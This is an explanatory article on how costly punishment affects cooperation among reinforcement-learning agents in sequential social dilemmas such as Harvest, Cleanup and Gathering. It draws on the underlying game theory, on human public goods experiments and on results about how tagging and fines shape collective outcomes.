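# How costly punishment among learning agents enforces or suppresses cooperation in sequential social dilemmas

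## Sequential social dilemmas and the option to punish

In a social dilemma, selfish choices benefit the individual but leave the group worse off than cooperation would. For example, each crew in a shared fishery gains from an extra day's catch, but if every crew takes the extra day, the fish stock collapses. Similarly, farmers who share an irrigation canal would each rather leave the yearly repairs to their neighbours. Economists and political scientists have long studied social dilemmas with simple games on paper and with paid volunteers in laboratories. More recently, computer scientists have studied them with artificial agents that learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds. Researchers call these worlds, in which agents act over hundreds of steps, sequential social dilemmas.

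Many of the worlds include costly punishment, an action with which one agent, the punisher, can set back another, the target, at some loss to itself. When punishment takes points from both agents, it is negative-sum, meaning that it reduces the group's total reward. The group can then gain overall only if the punishment changes what agents do afterwards. In some experiments it has done that, by making selfish behaviour unprofitable. In others, the agents punished cooperators, or lost more through punishing than they gained from the extra cooperation.

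### From one choice to a thousand steps

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest social dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) starts from a version in which both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who follow that reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3.

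Game theorists write R for the payoff of mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for the temptation payoff of a lone defector and S for the "sucker" payoff of a lone cooperator. A two-player game is a social dilemma when

- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being the sucker;
- 2R > T + S, so that taking turns at exploiting each other is no better than cooperating;
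- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. Chicken (R = 3, T = 4, S = 1, P = 0) has only greed, because a player wants to exploit a cooperator but would rather give way than clash with a defector. The Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0) has only fear, because players gain nothing by defecting on a cooperator and defect only when they doubt their partner. Punishment has to remove the gain from defecting if players are greedy, but if fear is their only reason to defect, they keep cooperating without punishment once they expect cooperation from each other.

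All three games treat cooperation as a single move. Restraint in a fishery is a pattern of conduct over a season, and Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperativeness belongs to such patterns and not to elementary actions. They therefore moved the dilemma into a Markov game, a formal description of a world that changes step by step. At each step the world is in some state, for instance a map with agents and apples at certain positions. Every agent sees part of the map and picks an action, such as stepping forward or turning left. The combined actions, together with chance, determine the next state and each agent's own reward. A policy is an agent's rule for acting: for each thing the agent might observe, it gives the probability of each action. The agent's aim is to maximise its expected discounted return,

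V = E[ r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … ],

where r(t) is its reward at step t and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Leibo and colleagues set γ to 0.99 by default. At that value a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of a reward now, and one 300 steps away for about 5%, so a collapse late in the game weighs little on what an agent does early.

The agents in these early experiments are independent learners. Each one learns from its own observations and its own reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In the Q-learning method that Leibo and colleagues used, an agent keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the future reward that action a will bring after observation o, and after each step it corrects the estimate:

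Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ].

Here α is the learning rate, o′ is the next observation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available then. The formula does not include other agents' rewards. Agents also do not reason about how the others learn, even though that learning keeps changing their environment. An independent learner therefore cannot punish in order to reform another agent, because the learning rule gives a punishment no credit for any improvement it causes in the target's behavior in later games.

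### When a world counts as a dilemma

To decide whether a Markov game is a social dilemma, researchers must define which policies count as cooperation and which as defection. Leibo and colleagues do this with a measure of behaviour and two thresholds. In their apple-gathering game, the measure is how often an agent fires a beam that temporarily removes its rival. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. The researchers then play the policies against each other and enter the average long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the table meets the four conditions above from at least some starting states. The labels depend on the researchers' judgement, and in this game they classify agents as defectors for frequently firing the beam, an action that later work treats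 as punishment.

A two-by-two table cannot hold a group of five. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to any number of players N. Let C(k) be the average payoff of a player who cooperates while k of the others do, and D(k) the payoff of a player who defects in the same company. The conditions become:

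- C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection;
- C(N − 1) > C(0): cooperating with everyone beats cooperating alone;
- fear, D(k) > C(k) when k is small, or greed, D(k) > C(k) when k is large, or both.

Hughes and colleagues define their payoffs by the total number of cooperators, which would leave a cooperator's payoff undefined when that total is zero. Counting only the other players who cooperate avoids this problem. This version omits the condition about taking turns.

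A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots C(k) and D(k) as two lines against k. In the example below, four herders share a pasture, cooperating means keeping a small herd, and the payoffs are invented.

| Other herders who cooperate (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating, C(k) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Payoff for defecting, D(k) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

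The defection line lies 2 points above the cooperation line at every value of k, so a herder gains by defecting whatever the others do. The gap at the left end represents fear, and the gap at the right end represents greed. The only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, is for all four herders to defect and get 3 points each. Both lines slope upward because each herder who switches to cooperation adds 2 points to each of the other three, while giving up 2 points. The group's total therefore rises from 12 when all defect to 28 when all cooperate.

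The herders face a different problem if the lines cross. If defectors got 3, 4, 4 and 5 instead, a herder would do better by defecting only when fewer than two others cooperated. Universal cooperation would then also be stable, and the difficulty would be reaching it. Punishment lowers the defection line. In the original example, a fine of 3 on every defector would lower it to 0, 2, 4 and 6, below the cooperation line at every point, provided that somebody is willing to impose the fine.

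Hughes and colleagues add the notion of an intertemporal social dilemma, in which defecting is the best policy over any sufficiently short horizon, but its damage builds up slowly. Both games in their study are of this kind.

### Harvest and Cleanup

In Harvest, agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth 1 point. An apple grows back only if there are others nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' five-agent version, the probability per step that an empty spot regains its apple depends on how many apples remain within two squares, counting horizontal and vertical moves. It is 0 for none, 0.005 for one, 0.02 for two and 0.05 for three or more. An apple therefore takes 20 steps on average to return with three neighbours and 200 with one, which is a fifth of the 1,000-step episode. A patch picked bare stays bare until the game resets. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which cooperating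 means holding back. A cooperative agent leaves the last apples in a thin patch and looks for a denser one, even though another agent may take the apples it left.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game, with different regrowth probabilities (0.01 for one or two neighbouring apples, 0.05 for three or four and 0.1 for more) and, in most experiments, twelve agents. Its apples regrow faster than those in Hughes and colleagues' version if they have one neighbour or more than four, slower if they have two, and at the same rate if they have three or four. The sizes of results from the two versions are not directly comparable, because the stock recovers at a different pace and a different number of agents harvests from it.

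Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, where cooperating means working. Apples, again worth 1 point each, grow in a field that depends on a river some distance away. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 per step until it covers 40% of the water. The more waste there is, the slower the apples grow, in a straight line down to zero, and every episode begins with the river too dirty for any to grow at all. Agents can clear the waste with a cleaning beam, but an agent at the river is not in the field eating. Each would do best to stay among the apples while somebody else cleans, and if all of them do so nobody eats. (The supplement to the study gives the growth probability as 0.125x for a river of "saturation" x. That fits the rest of the description only if x stands for how far the river is from full saturation.)

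Nobody can work out a cooperative policy for these games by hand, so Hughes and colleagues trained agents to produce one. In Harvest, they forced some agents to show restraint by making them unable to pick apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small share in the group's reward. The resulting Schelling diagrams satisfied the conditions for a social dilemma in both games. This establishes the dilemma only for those trained policies, and some cleverer form of cooperation might escape it. The study's baseline agents, which were ordinary self-interested learners, did not find one and failed to reach good group outcomes in either game. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same two-player conditions, along with a ten-agent Harvest, to study agents with unequal rewards or abilities.

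### Measuring what happens to a group

An agent's own score is a poor measure of how well its group is doing, because all the agents can get better at picking apples and deplete the stock as a result. Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures of the group's condition, each an average over many episodes. In an episode of T steps with N agents, rᵢ(t) is agent i's reward at step t, and Gᵢ is the sum of its rewards over the episode.

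**Efficiency**, also known as collective return, is the group's total reward per step:

U = (Σᵢ Gᵢ) / T.

**Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Gᵢ − Gⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Gᵢ).

It equals 1 when all N agents earn the same. If one agent earns everything, it falls to 1/N, or 0.2 in a group of five.

**Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

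S = (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ,

where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i receives a positive reward. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives a value near 500, while a group that strips the map at an even pace in the first 200 steps scores about 100.

**Peace** is the average number of agents in play, that is, not serving a time-out:

P = N − (1/T) Σᵢ Σₜ Iᵢ(t),

where Iᵢ(t) is 1 if agent i is timed out at step t and 0 otherwise. If each of twelve agents spends 100 of 1,000 steps out of the game, P is 10.8.

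Punishment complicates all four metrics. Efficiency adds up rewards, and a fine is a negative reward, so U already includes what agents lose by fining and being fined. A group may pick far more apples than before and still have a low U. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues report apple consumption next to collective return in Harvest, and the gap between the two curves shows how much reward the fines destroyed. Equality becomes unreliable when fines push the total reward towards zero, because the total is in the denominator. Sustainability measures when agents eat and gives little information about how much. An agent that eats a single apple, at step 900, has a tᵢ of 900. Peace counts only time-outs, so a group could lose all its reward to fines and still get a perfect score.

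### Why the agents can punish

The punishment action in sequential social dilemmas comes from experiments on people. Standard theory predicts that selfish players won't punish. Punishing a free-rider lowers the punisher's own payoff but benefits everyone, so each player leaves it to others. Because all players reason this way, nobody punishes, and the threat of punishment has no effect.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this on volunteers who shared a common-pool resource. They compared groups that could talk, groups that could sanction each other, and groups that talked once and could sanction from then on. Ostrom's later *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* gives the results in more detail. In each round the volunteers divided 25 tokens between the common pool and an outside option with a fixed return. Groups that could neither talk nor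 sanction overused the pool so heavily that their earnings were slightly below zero.

In the sanctioning experiments, players first went through ten rounds in which they could see what each person had put into the pool. After that, they could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. They imposed fines much more often than the predicted zero, mostly on the heaviest users, and more readily when the fee was low and the fine was large relative to it. With sanctions alone, groups rose to 39% of the maximum return, but the fees and fines wiped out the gain. Groups that had also talked once beforehand reached 85%, or 69% after subtracting fees and fines. Groups that talked before every round but had no sanctions averaged 62%. Cooperation rose whenever people could punish, but whether the group ended up richer depended largely on whether its members had first agreed on what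 to do.

Ostrom's team also invited experienced players back and let them decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four of the six groups agreed to have fines. They earned 93% of the maximum and broke their agreement only 4% of the time, while the other two groups averaged 56% of the maximum. Because the groups chose whether to have fines, some of the difference may come from who was in them.

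A second line of experiments used public goods games, the laboratory counterpart of Cleanup. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, a study of male volunteers from a German university, gives the payoffs of a typical version. Four players receive 20 money units each. The experimenters multiply every contributed unit by 1.6 and divide the result equally among the four, so each unit returns only 0.4 to its giver. If all four contribute everything, each gets 32. If one contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider gets 44 and the others get 24. On a Schelling diagram, the line for contributing nothing would lie 12 units above the line for contributing everything, however many of the other players contribute. After seeing what the others gave, players may spend some of their own money to punish them.

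In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, the economists Fehr and Gachter found that cooperators were widely willing to punish free-riders, even when it cost them money and could bring them no material benefit. In a further experiment, published in 2002, they found that cooperation flourished when players could punish and broke down when they could not. They attributed the punishment to negative emotions towards defectors. In later experiments, punishment backfired in some groups, but by the time researchers began to build environments for learning agents, the ability to punish seemed to be an important part of how people solve such dilemmas.

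Hughes and colleagues give this as their reason for making punishment available in both Harvest and Cleanup, through a fining beam that subtracts points. Perolat and colleagues modelled their game on a real-time computer experiment in which people could pay to fine one another, but replaced the fine with a time-out beam that temporarily removes the target. Being able to punish does not give agents a motive to do so. Fehr and Gachter's volunteers were already prone to anger at free-riders, whereas an independent learner learns how often to fire its beam only from its own past rewards.

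## What one act of punishment costs and what it must achieve

One act of punishment reduces the punisher's reward by c and the target's by δ, so the group's total reward immediately falls by c + δ. Researchers choose c and δ when they build an environment, and their choices have varied so much that a result about punishment in one environment may not hold in another.

Perolat and colleagues' time-out beam removes its target from Harvest for 25 steps and changes nobody's score. The fining beam that Hughes and colleagues used takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits, but nothing if it misses. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, built a foraging game in which a berry is worth 4 points and a hit takes 20 points from the punisher and 35 from the target. One type of berry is poisonous.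 In some versions, the other agents see an agent change colour when it eats this berry, and whoever hits a "marked" agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) sets c equal to δ in all its games. In a public goods game, for instance, both are 0.7. In the human experiments of *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player.

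| Punishment | Punisher | Target | Group | Extra output that makes up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-out beam | 0 | 0, but 25 steps out of play | 0 | Depends on the apples missed |
| Fining beam | −1 | −50 | −51 | 51 apples |
| Berry game, unmarked target | −20 | −35 | −55 | About 14 berries |
| Berry game, marked target | +15 | −35 | −20 | 5 berries |
| Public goods game with c = δ | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.4 | 0.7 of a contribution |
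| Public goods game with people | −1 | −3 | −4 | About 7 tokens contributed |

The last column is the group's loss divided by what one apple, berry or contribution adds to the group's total. A contribution of 1 adds 2 in the game with c = δ, and a contributed token adds 0.6 in the game played by people.

A time-out still takes time from both agents. The punisher has to chase and aim, and the target cannot eat for 25 of the episode's 1,000 steps. If the target had been picking an apple every five steps, it misses five apples. But those apples stay on the map, where other agents can eat them or they can help new ones grow, so the group may lose nothing. Some designs combine a time-out with a fine. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test worlds for learning agents, includes a berry-growing game called Allelopathic Harvest. In this game, a second hit within 50 steps removes the target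 for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

The group loses c + δ, but the punisher loses only c. With the fining beam, an agent gives up one apple's worth of reward to remove 50 apples' worth from another agent, so an independent learner's own score gives it little reason not to fire. In the berry game, by contrast, a punisher that hits an unmarked agent loses the equivalent of five berries. Köster and colleagues' populations learned to avoid such hits before they learned anything else.

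Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, tested how the ratio of δ to c affects cooperation among people. Groups of four played ten rounds of the standard public goods game, in which each contributed token returns 0.4 to every player. A punishment point cost 1 token in every version and removed 1, 2, 3 or 4 tokens from the target, depending on the version. When it removed 1, so that c = δ, contributions declined over the rounds, as they did without punishment, and groups earned less than those that could not punish. Groups made up their early losses only in the last two rounds when the harm was 2, from the seventh round when it was 3, and from the fourth when it was 4. Each version had only six groups, but average contributions rose with the harm in every round after the first.

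Unlike people, Tang and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate when c = δ. The agents punish according to a built-in rule that adapts to the target's response, so they do not have to find punishing worthwhile.

### The incentive condition

Take a group of n agents, and suppose that each of the others punishes a defector with probability qD and a cooperator with probability qC. Let g be the private gain from defecting, meaning what an agent adds to its own reward by defecting when nobody punishes. A defector gains g and expects to lose (n − 1)δqD to punishment. A cooperator expects to lose (n − 1)δqC. What the agent spends on punishing others is the same in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison. Cooperating pays better when

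(n − 1)δ(qD − qC) > g.

The difference qD − qC is the group's selectivity. It is 1 if agents punish every defector and no cooperator, 0 if they punish both equally often, and negative if they punish cooperators more often. The cost c does not appear in the condition. The condition also does not depend on the overall amount of punishment, because adding the same probability to qD and qC leaves the difference unchanged.

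Tang and colleagues' public goods game has n = 5 players with an endowment of 1 each. The game triples whatever the players contribute and divides it equally among all five. A player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back 3/5 = 0.6, so the gain from keeping the endowment is g = 0.4. With δ = 0.7, the four other players can together take 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 from a free-rider. Contributing pays better if

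2.8(qD − qC) > 0.4,

or if selectivity exceeds 1/7, about 0.14. If the players never punish contributors, it is enough for each of them to punish a given free-rider slightly more often than one round in seven.

The group's accounts are separate from this. If nobody contributes, the five players keep 1 each, for a total of 5. If everybody contributes, they get 3 each, for a total of 15, so full cooperation is worth 10. Five players can punish each other in 20 ways (each of the five has four possible targets), and each punishment destroys 1.4. Everyone punishing everyone therefore destroys 28. When all contribute, the expected loss is 28qC, which reaches 10 when qC is about 0.36. A group that punishes its contributors 36% of the time has thrown away everything it gained by cooperating. (Had each 0.7 gone from the target to another player at no charge, the deterrent could have been just as strong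 with no loss to the total.)

The table below gives both sets of accounts for five invented patterns of punishment. The last column compares a group in which everybody contributes with one in which nobody contributes or punishes.

| qD | qC | Selectivity | Gain from free-riding, after punishment | Group's gain if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.44 | 10 |
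| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.16 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | −4 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.96 | 1.6 |

Whether punishment encourages or discourages cooperation depends on the sign of selectivity. When selectivity is positive, punishment makes free-riding less attractive, and above 0.14 it makes contributing the better choice. At zero, the players lose reward to punishment but their incentives don't change. When selectivity is negative, the same action with the same c and δ increases the advantage of free-riding, from 0.40 to 0.96 in the last row, so it suppresses cooperation that might have survived without punishment.

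In the third row, punishment makes contributing the better choice for each player but leaves the group slightly worse off than if nobody had contributed or punished.

Hughes and colleagues also assume selectivity in their theoretical explanation of how fines can sustain cooperation. They offer two reasons why defectors might attract more fines than cooperators. In Harvest, an agent that keeps away from the punisher may leave apples alone as a result, and punishers may avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation. Neither reason guarantees that defectors will attract more fines in other environments.

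### Missing the guilty and hitting the innocent

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reaches the same condition in the economics of crime. A person who could gain g from a crime faces a fine f if convicted. The court convicts an innocent person with probability ε₁ and acquits a guilty one with probability ε₂. The fine deters the crime if f(1 − ε₁ − ε₂) > g. Here qD is 1 − ε₂ and qC is ε₁, so the bracket equals qD − qC, with one court in place of n − 1 punishers.

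Png showed in 1986 that punishing one more innocent person weakens deterrence exactly as much as missing one more offender. This equality does not hold for people who dislike risk, because a fine hurts an honest person more than a thief, who pays it out of a larger sum. Rizzolli and Stanca let laboratory participants steal from one another under different error rates. Both errors weakened deterrence, and wrongful punishment weakened it more, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters held the expected utility gain from stealing constant. Agents that maximise expected reward are indifferent to risk, so in theory the two errors weaken deterrence equally for them.

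Punishing a cooperator by mistake wastes more of the group's resources than failing to punish a defector. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) point out in *Better that ten guilty persons escape* that a wrongful conviction weakens deterrence and also spends resources on punishment, while a wrongful acquittal saves those resources. In the public goods example, raising qC by 0.1 reduces the deterrent by 0.28, as does lowering qD by 0.1. If everyone is contributing, however, the increase in qC destroys 2.8 per round, while the decrease in qD destroys nothing. A group that cannot be certain who defected therefore has reason to leave doubtful cases unpunished, provided that its selectivity stays above the threshold.

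People vary widely in how selectively they punish. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In Boston, where players seldom punished contributors, a player spent an average of 2.74 tokens to punish someone who had given 11 to 20 tokens less than the punisher. Each token spent took 3 from the person punished, so three such punishers would take about 25 tokens from a free-rider. This is well above what the incentive condition requires, because the free-rider saved at most 12 tokens by not contributing.

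In some other cities, players punished those who matched or exceeded their own contributions as harshly as they punished free-riders. Where players punished these contributors more, low contributors who were punished tended to raise their next contribution by less (a correlation of −0.87 across the 16 cities). Average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the endowment. These results fit the condition, but the cities also differed in other ways, and Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people in some of them may have felt less ashamed when punished.

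### A threat and its use

When everybody contributes, the group's loss is 28qC, whatever the value of qD. Players who are ready to punish every free-rider every time therefore keep the full 10 if nobody free-rides, but the same readiness causes heavy losses while defection is common. The next table gives the group's gain or loss when players never punish contributors, again compared with a group in which nobody contributes or punishes.

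| Number of contributors | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Free-riders punished one time in five (qD = 0.2) | 10 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 | −2.5 | −5.6 |
| Free-riders punished every time (qD = 1) | 10 | 2.4 | −5.2 | −12.8 | −20.4 | −28 |

Both levels of punishment are high enough to make contributing worthwhile. With the harsher one, just two players who don't learn can push the group's earnings below zero. If all five players free-ride and punish each other for one round, they need almost three rounds of full cooperation to recover the losses. The effect of punishment on a group's welfare depends on how long the early losses last and how many rounds follow them. Engelmann and Nikiforakis describe this pattern in experiments on people, where allowing punishment often lowers earnings, but earnings tend to recover as cooperation grows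 and players have less to punish.

Learning agents can follow the same course. In the berry game, the number of hits on marked agents first rose, as the agents became better at punishing, and then fell along with the number of forbidden berries eaten. Tang and colleagues tried a version of their agents that punished every act it classed as a defection. When these agents trained together, they learned not to defect, so they soon had little to punish. Against a scripted opponent that defected regardless of punishment, they kept punishing at a high rate and losing reward by doing so.

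Rare punishment is weak evidence of a working threat, because agents that have never learned to punish also do it rarely. Researchers can tell these cases apart by forcing an agent to defect and measuring what happens to it. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) studied trading agents that had settled on an outcome better for them than competition. Deviations from it had become more frequent until about episode 18,000 of training and then declined, as they would if deterrence were working. To test whether deterrence explained the decline, the study forced one agent to deviate and compared its trading costs with and without the other agent's learned response.

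*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) shows that apparent punishment may not deter. It examined 2,048 pricing agents trained by Q-learning, whose reactions to price cuts had looked like punishment. The agents' behaviour did not depend on whether their opponent would retaliate. When they played an opponent that would permanently abandon high prices after a single undercut, 1,577 of them undercut it within four periods.

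The standard prediction is that selfish players who reason ahead will not punish, even over a known number of rounds, so their threats are not credible. Punishing in the last round can no longer change anyone's behaviour, so nobody does it, and the same argument then applies to each earlier round in turn. Independent learners do not reason this way. A threat influences them only if, in their own experience, defecting has lost them more reward than it gained. Some agents must therefore actually punish, and lose reward by doing so, before a threat can deter defection at little loss to the punisher.

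### What the arithmetic omits

The incentive condition compares two fixed choices and assumes that agents will find the better one, but learning agents don't always do so. In the public goods game, if free-riders are always punished and contributors never are, the condition is met whenever δ exceeds 0.1. Tang and colleagues trained agents with many combinations of c and δ, in steps of 0.1, and got full cooperation at every c up to 1.4 only when δ was at least 0.3. At δ = 0.2, they got it only if c was 0.4 or less. They regard this as highly consistent with the theory, but agents needed two or three times the harm that the condition requires, and c affected the results even though it cancels out of the condition. They attribute this to a small δ deterring too little and a high c hindering agents from learning to cooperate.

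The condition also assumes that each of the n − 1 other agents has a chance to punish, whereas in a grid world a punisher has to see the defection, get within range and aim. If only one of the four other players could reach a free-rider, the maximum harm would drop from 2.8 to 0.7, and the selectivity required would rise from 0.14 to 0.57. Köster and colleagues note that whether an agent punishes depends partly on its skill and on the berries it gives up in the meantime, and that agents sometimes hit the wrong target. So in these worlds qD and qC result from training and change as the agents improve. A large δ can make up for having few punishers in range. With a 50-point fine and a single agent in range, a selectivity just above 0.02 is enough to outweigh the 1 point gained by taking an apple that should have stayed on the tree.

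Finally, the public goods game has no resource that grows or shrinks. The gain from free-riding is 0.4 whatever the others do, and punishment affects the group only through lost reward and changed behaviour. In Harvest, the gain from taking an apple depends on how many are left and who else is nearby. Removing an agent for 25 steps also gives the apples time to grow back, even if the agent had not been overharvesting and learns nothing from the time-out. A time-out can therefore help the group even when selectivity is zero.

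## How agents learn to remove each other from a shared resource

An agent earns no points for hitting a rival with the time-out beam, and the researchers who first used the beam did not tell agents when to fire it. Whether the agents fired depended on what they could gain while a rival was gone.

### Gathering

In Gathering, a game by Leibo and colleagues, two players collect apples worth 1 point each. An apple reappears a fixed number of steps after a player eats it, however many other apples are left, so the players cannot exhaust the supply. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead. A player that takes two hits leaves the game for a set number of steps, which Leibo and colleagues call tagging. Tagging changes neither player's score, so a player's only reason to tag its rival is to collect apples alone while the rival is gone.

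Suppose one apple appears every five steps and two equally quick players share the supply. Over 25 steps, each gets 2.5 apples, but a player whose rival is out of the game gets all 5. A 25-step time-out is therefore worth 2.5 apples to the tagger, minus whatever it misses while it turns and aims. A time-out twice as long is worth twice as much. But if apples come back faster than one player can pick them, the tagger gains nothing from removing its rival.

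Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps under many combinations of apple supply and time-out length, and measured how often the agents fired their beams while both were in play. The agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or time-outs were longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where beam use changed later, it nearly always increased.

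An independent learner gets no credit for reforming its rival, but it still gains from shooting it, because the extra apples it collects during the time-out count towards its own return. Those apples arrive some steps after the shot, so agents that discounted the future more steeply fired less. (With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away counts for 78% of an apple now, but with 0.9 it counts for only 7%.) Agents with larger neural networks fired more. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of hitting a moving rival, which is harder to learn than picking apples because picking hardly depends on what the rival does. Agents with a larger store of past experience fired less, because it helped them more with dodging than with aiming.

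Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones. Most of the social dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which a player can take all the apples by removing its rival (greed) and the rival can do the same (fear). Two aggressive players took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, but both would have earned more if neither had fired. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never had the apples to itself.

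Tagging is harmful in Gathering because the apples need no protection. In Harvest, tagging can also preserve the stock of apples, which does need protection.

### Twelve agents on one commons

Perolat and colleagues put twelve agents on a large open map and gave them the 25-step time-out beam, which needs only one hit. They designed the map so that one agent could not exhaust the apples but several together easily could. They also trained one agent alone on a smaller map, and it learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples, so these agents could learn restraint when no one else was there to take the apples they left.

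In a group, the agents went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity. At first the agents moved at random and ate the apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and the collective return was close to its peak. Over roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents learned to head for dense patches. They also fired less and less, and Perolat and colleagues conclude that the agents learned not to tag because they found no benefit in it. Some of the decline probably came from a drop in random exploration, since the agents chose all their actions at random at the start but only a tenth of them by the end. With eight actions available, random choice alone produces a shot every eight steps on average at the start and every 80 at the end.

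From about episode 900, the agents were skilled enough at harvesting to deplete the commons. They harvested so fast that the apples could not recover, leaving the map bare about 500 steps into an episode. All of the agents got fewer apples as a result, and at the lowest point they collected less than half as many per episode as when they had moved at random.

The recovery began at about episode 1500. With apples scarce, an agent could gain by removing a rival that was about to take one. Agents first tagged each other over the last few apples, then gradually began to do so when apples were more plentiful. Peace, the average number of agents in play, fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels and the stock lasted the whole episode.

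Agents in Gathering also fired more when apples were scarce. The experimenters set the scarcity in that game, whereas the agents in Harvest created it themselves by learning to harvest well.

It is unclear how regularly groups go through these phases. A reviewer of Perolat and colleagues' paper asked how many runs the learning curves averaged over, and the published version does not give a number.

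### Why the apples came back

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a drop in the number of active harvesters. Frequent tagging reduces the pressure on the stock even if the remaining agents are as greedy as before. A large effect requires a lot of tagging. Twelve agents have 12,000 agent-steps in a 1,000-step episode, and each time-out removes 25 of them. To lower the average number in play from twelve to nine, the group would need 120 time-outs per episode, or ten per agent.

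A control group of the same kind, trained without the tagging action, had considerably lower final sustainability and frequently used up the apples before the episode ended. This is good evidence that the beam caused the recovery, but weaker evidence that the time-outs themselves did, because the beam has other effects. Agents spend time chasing and aiming when they could be eating, and they may avoid patches where they are likely to be hit.

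Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) also found evidence that the number of harvesters matters. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, they trained self-interested agents on Commons Harvest, a later version of the game with six apple patches, and added agents one at a time. Groups of two to four kept up a good collective return in all five runs. With five to seven agents, the return collapsed because the agents quickly ate all the apples and none could regrow. The return was highest with a single agent.

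A harvester that shares a patch gets the whole benefit of each apple it eats but bears only part of the damage. Suppose that eating one of the last apples prevents five others from growing. A lone harvester would lose five apples to gain one, so it would do better to leave the apple alone. If twelve agents shared the patch equally, the one that ate the apple would lose only 5/12 of an apple, or about 0.4, and would still come out ahead.

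Willis and colleagues also trained groups of seven agents that shared their rewards equally. These groups no longer collapsed, but they still collected fewer apples than the single agent. All seven would have earned more if one had harvested while the other six waited in an empty corner. Removing agents from a game this crowded can therefore raise the total harvest even if no agent learns to harvest better.

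However, a group with a time-out beam doesn't always recover. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) rebuilt Harvest with ten agents that learned by a similar method and trained them for 10,000 episodes in each of ten runs. With no other mechanism added, the average return per agent peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260, which means the agents were eating most of their apples in the first half of the episode. Perolat and colleagues' agents had begun to recover after 1,500 episodes, but Wu describes no recovery.

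Wu's game differed somewhat from Perolat and colleagues' game. For example, Wu's agents could see only five squares in each direction, while Perolat and colleagues' agents could see 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. Agents that see less have fewer chances to spot a rival and fire, which may have kept Wu's agents from tagging often enough. Whatever the cause, self-interested learners can have a time-out beam for a long time and still deplete the stock.

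### One armed agent and its territory

If one agent could keep all others out of part of the map, it would be like the lone harvester. Any apples it left for regrowth would still be there later, so it would have good reason to leave some. Economists make the same argument for private property: owners look after a fenced resource because the future harvest is theirs alone.

To see whether agents would discover this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. The armed agent learned to hold a territory, and in one typical episode it kept the others out of the lower left corner of the map. Over repeated runs, the armed agents moved within a smaller area than the unarmed ones and collected more apples. The armed agents generally kept a healthy stock of apples inside their territories, while the unarmed agents depleted the rest of the map.

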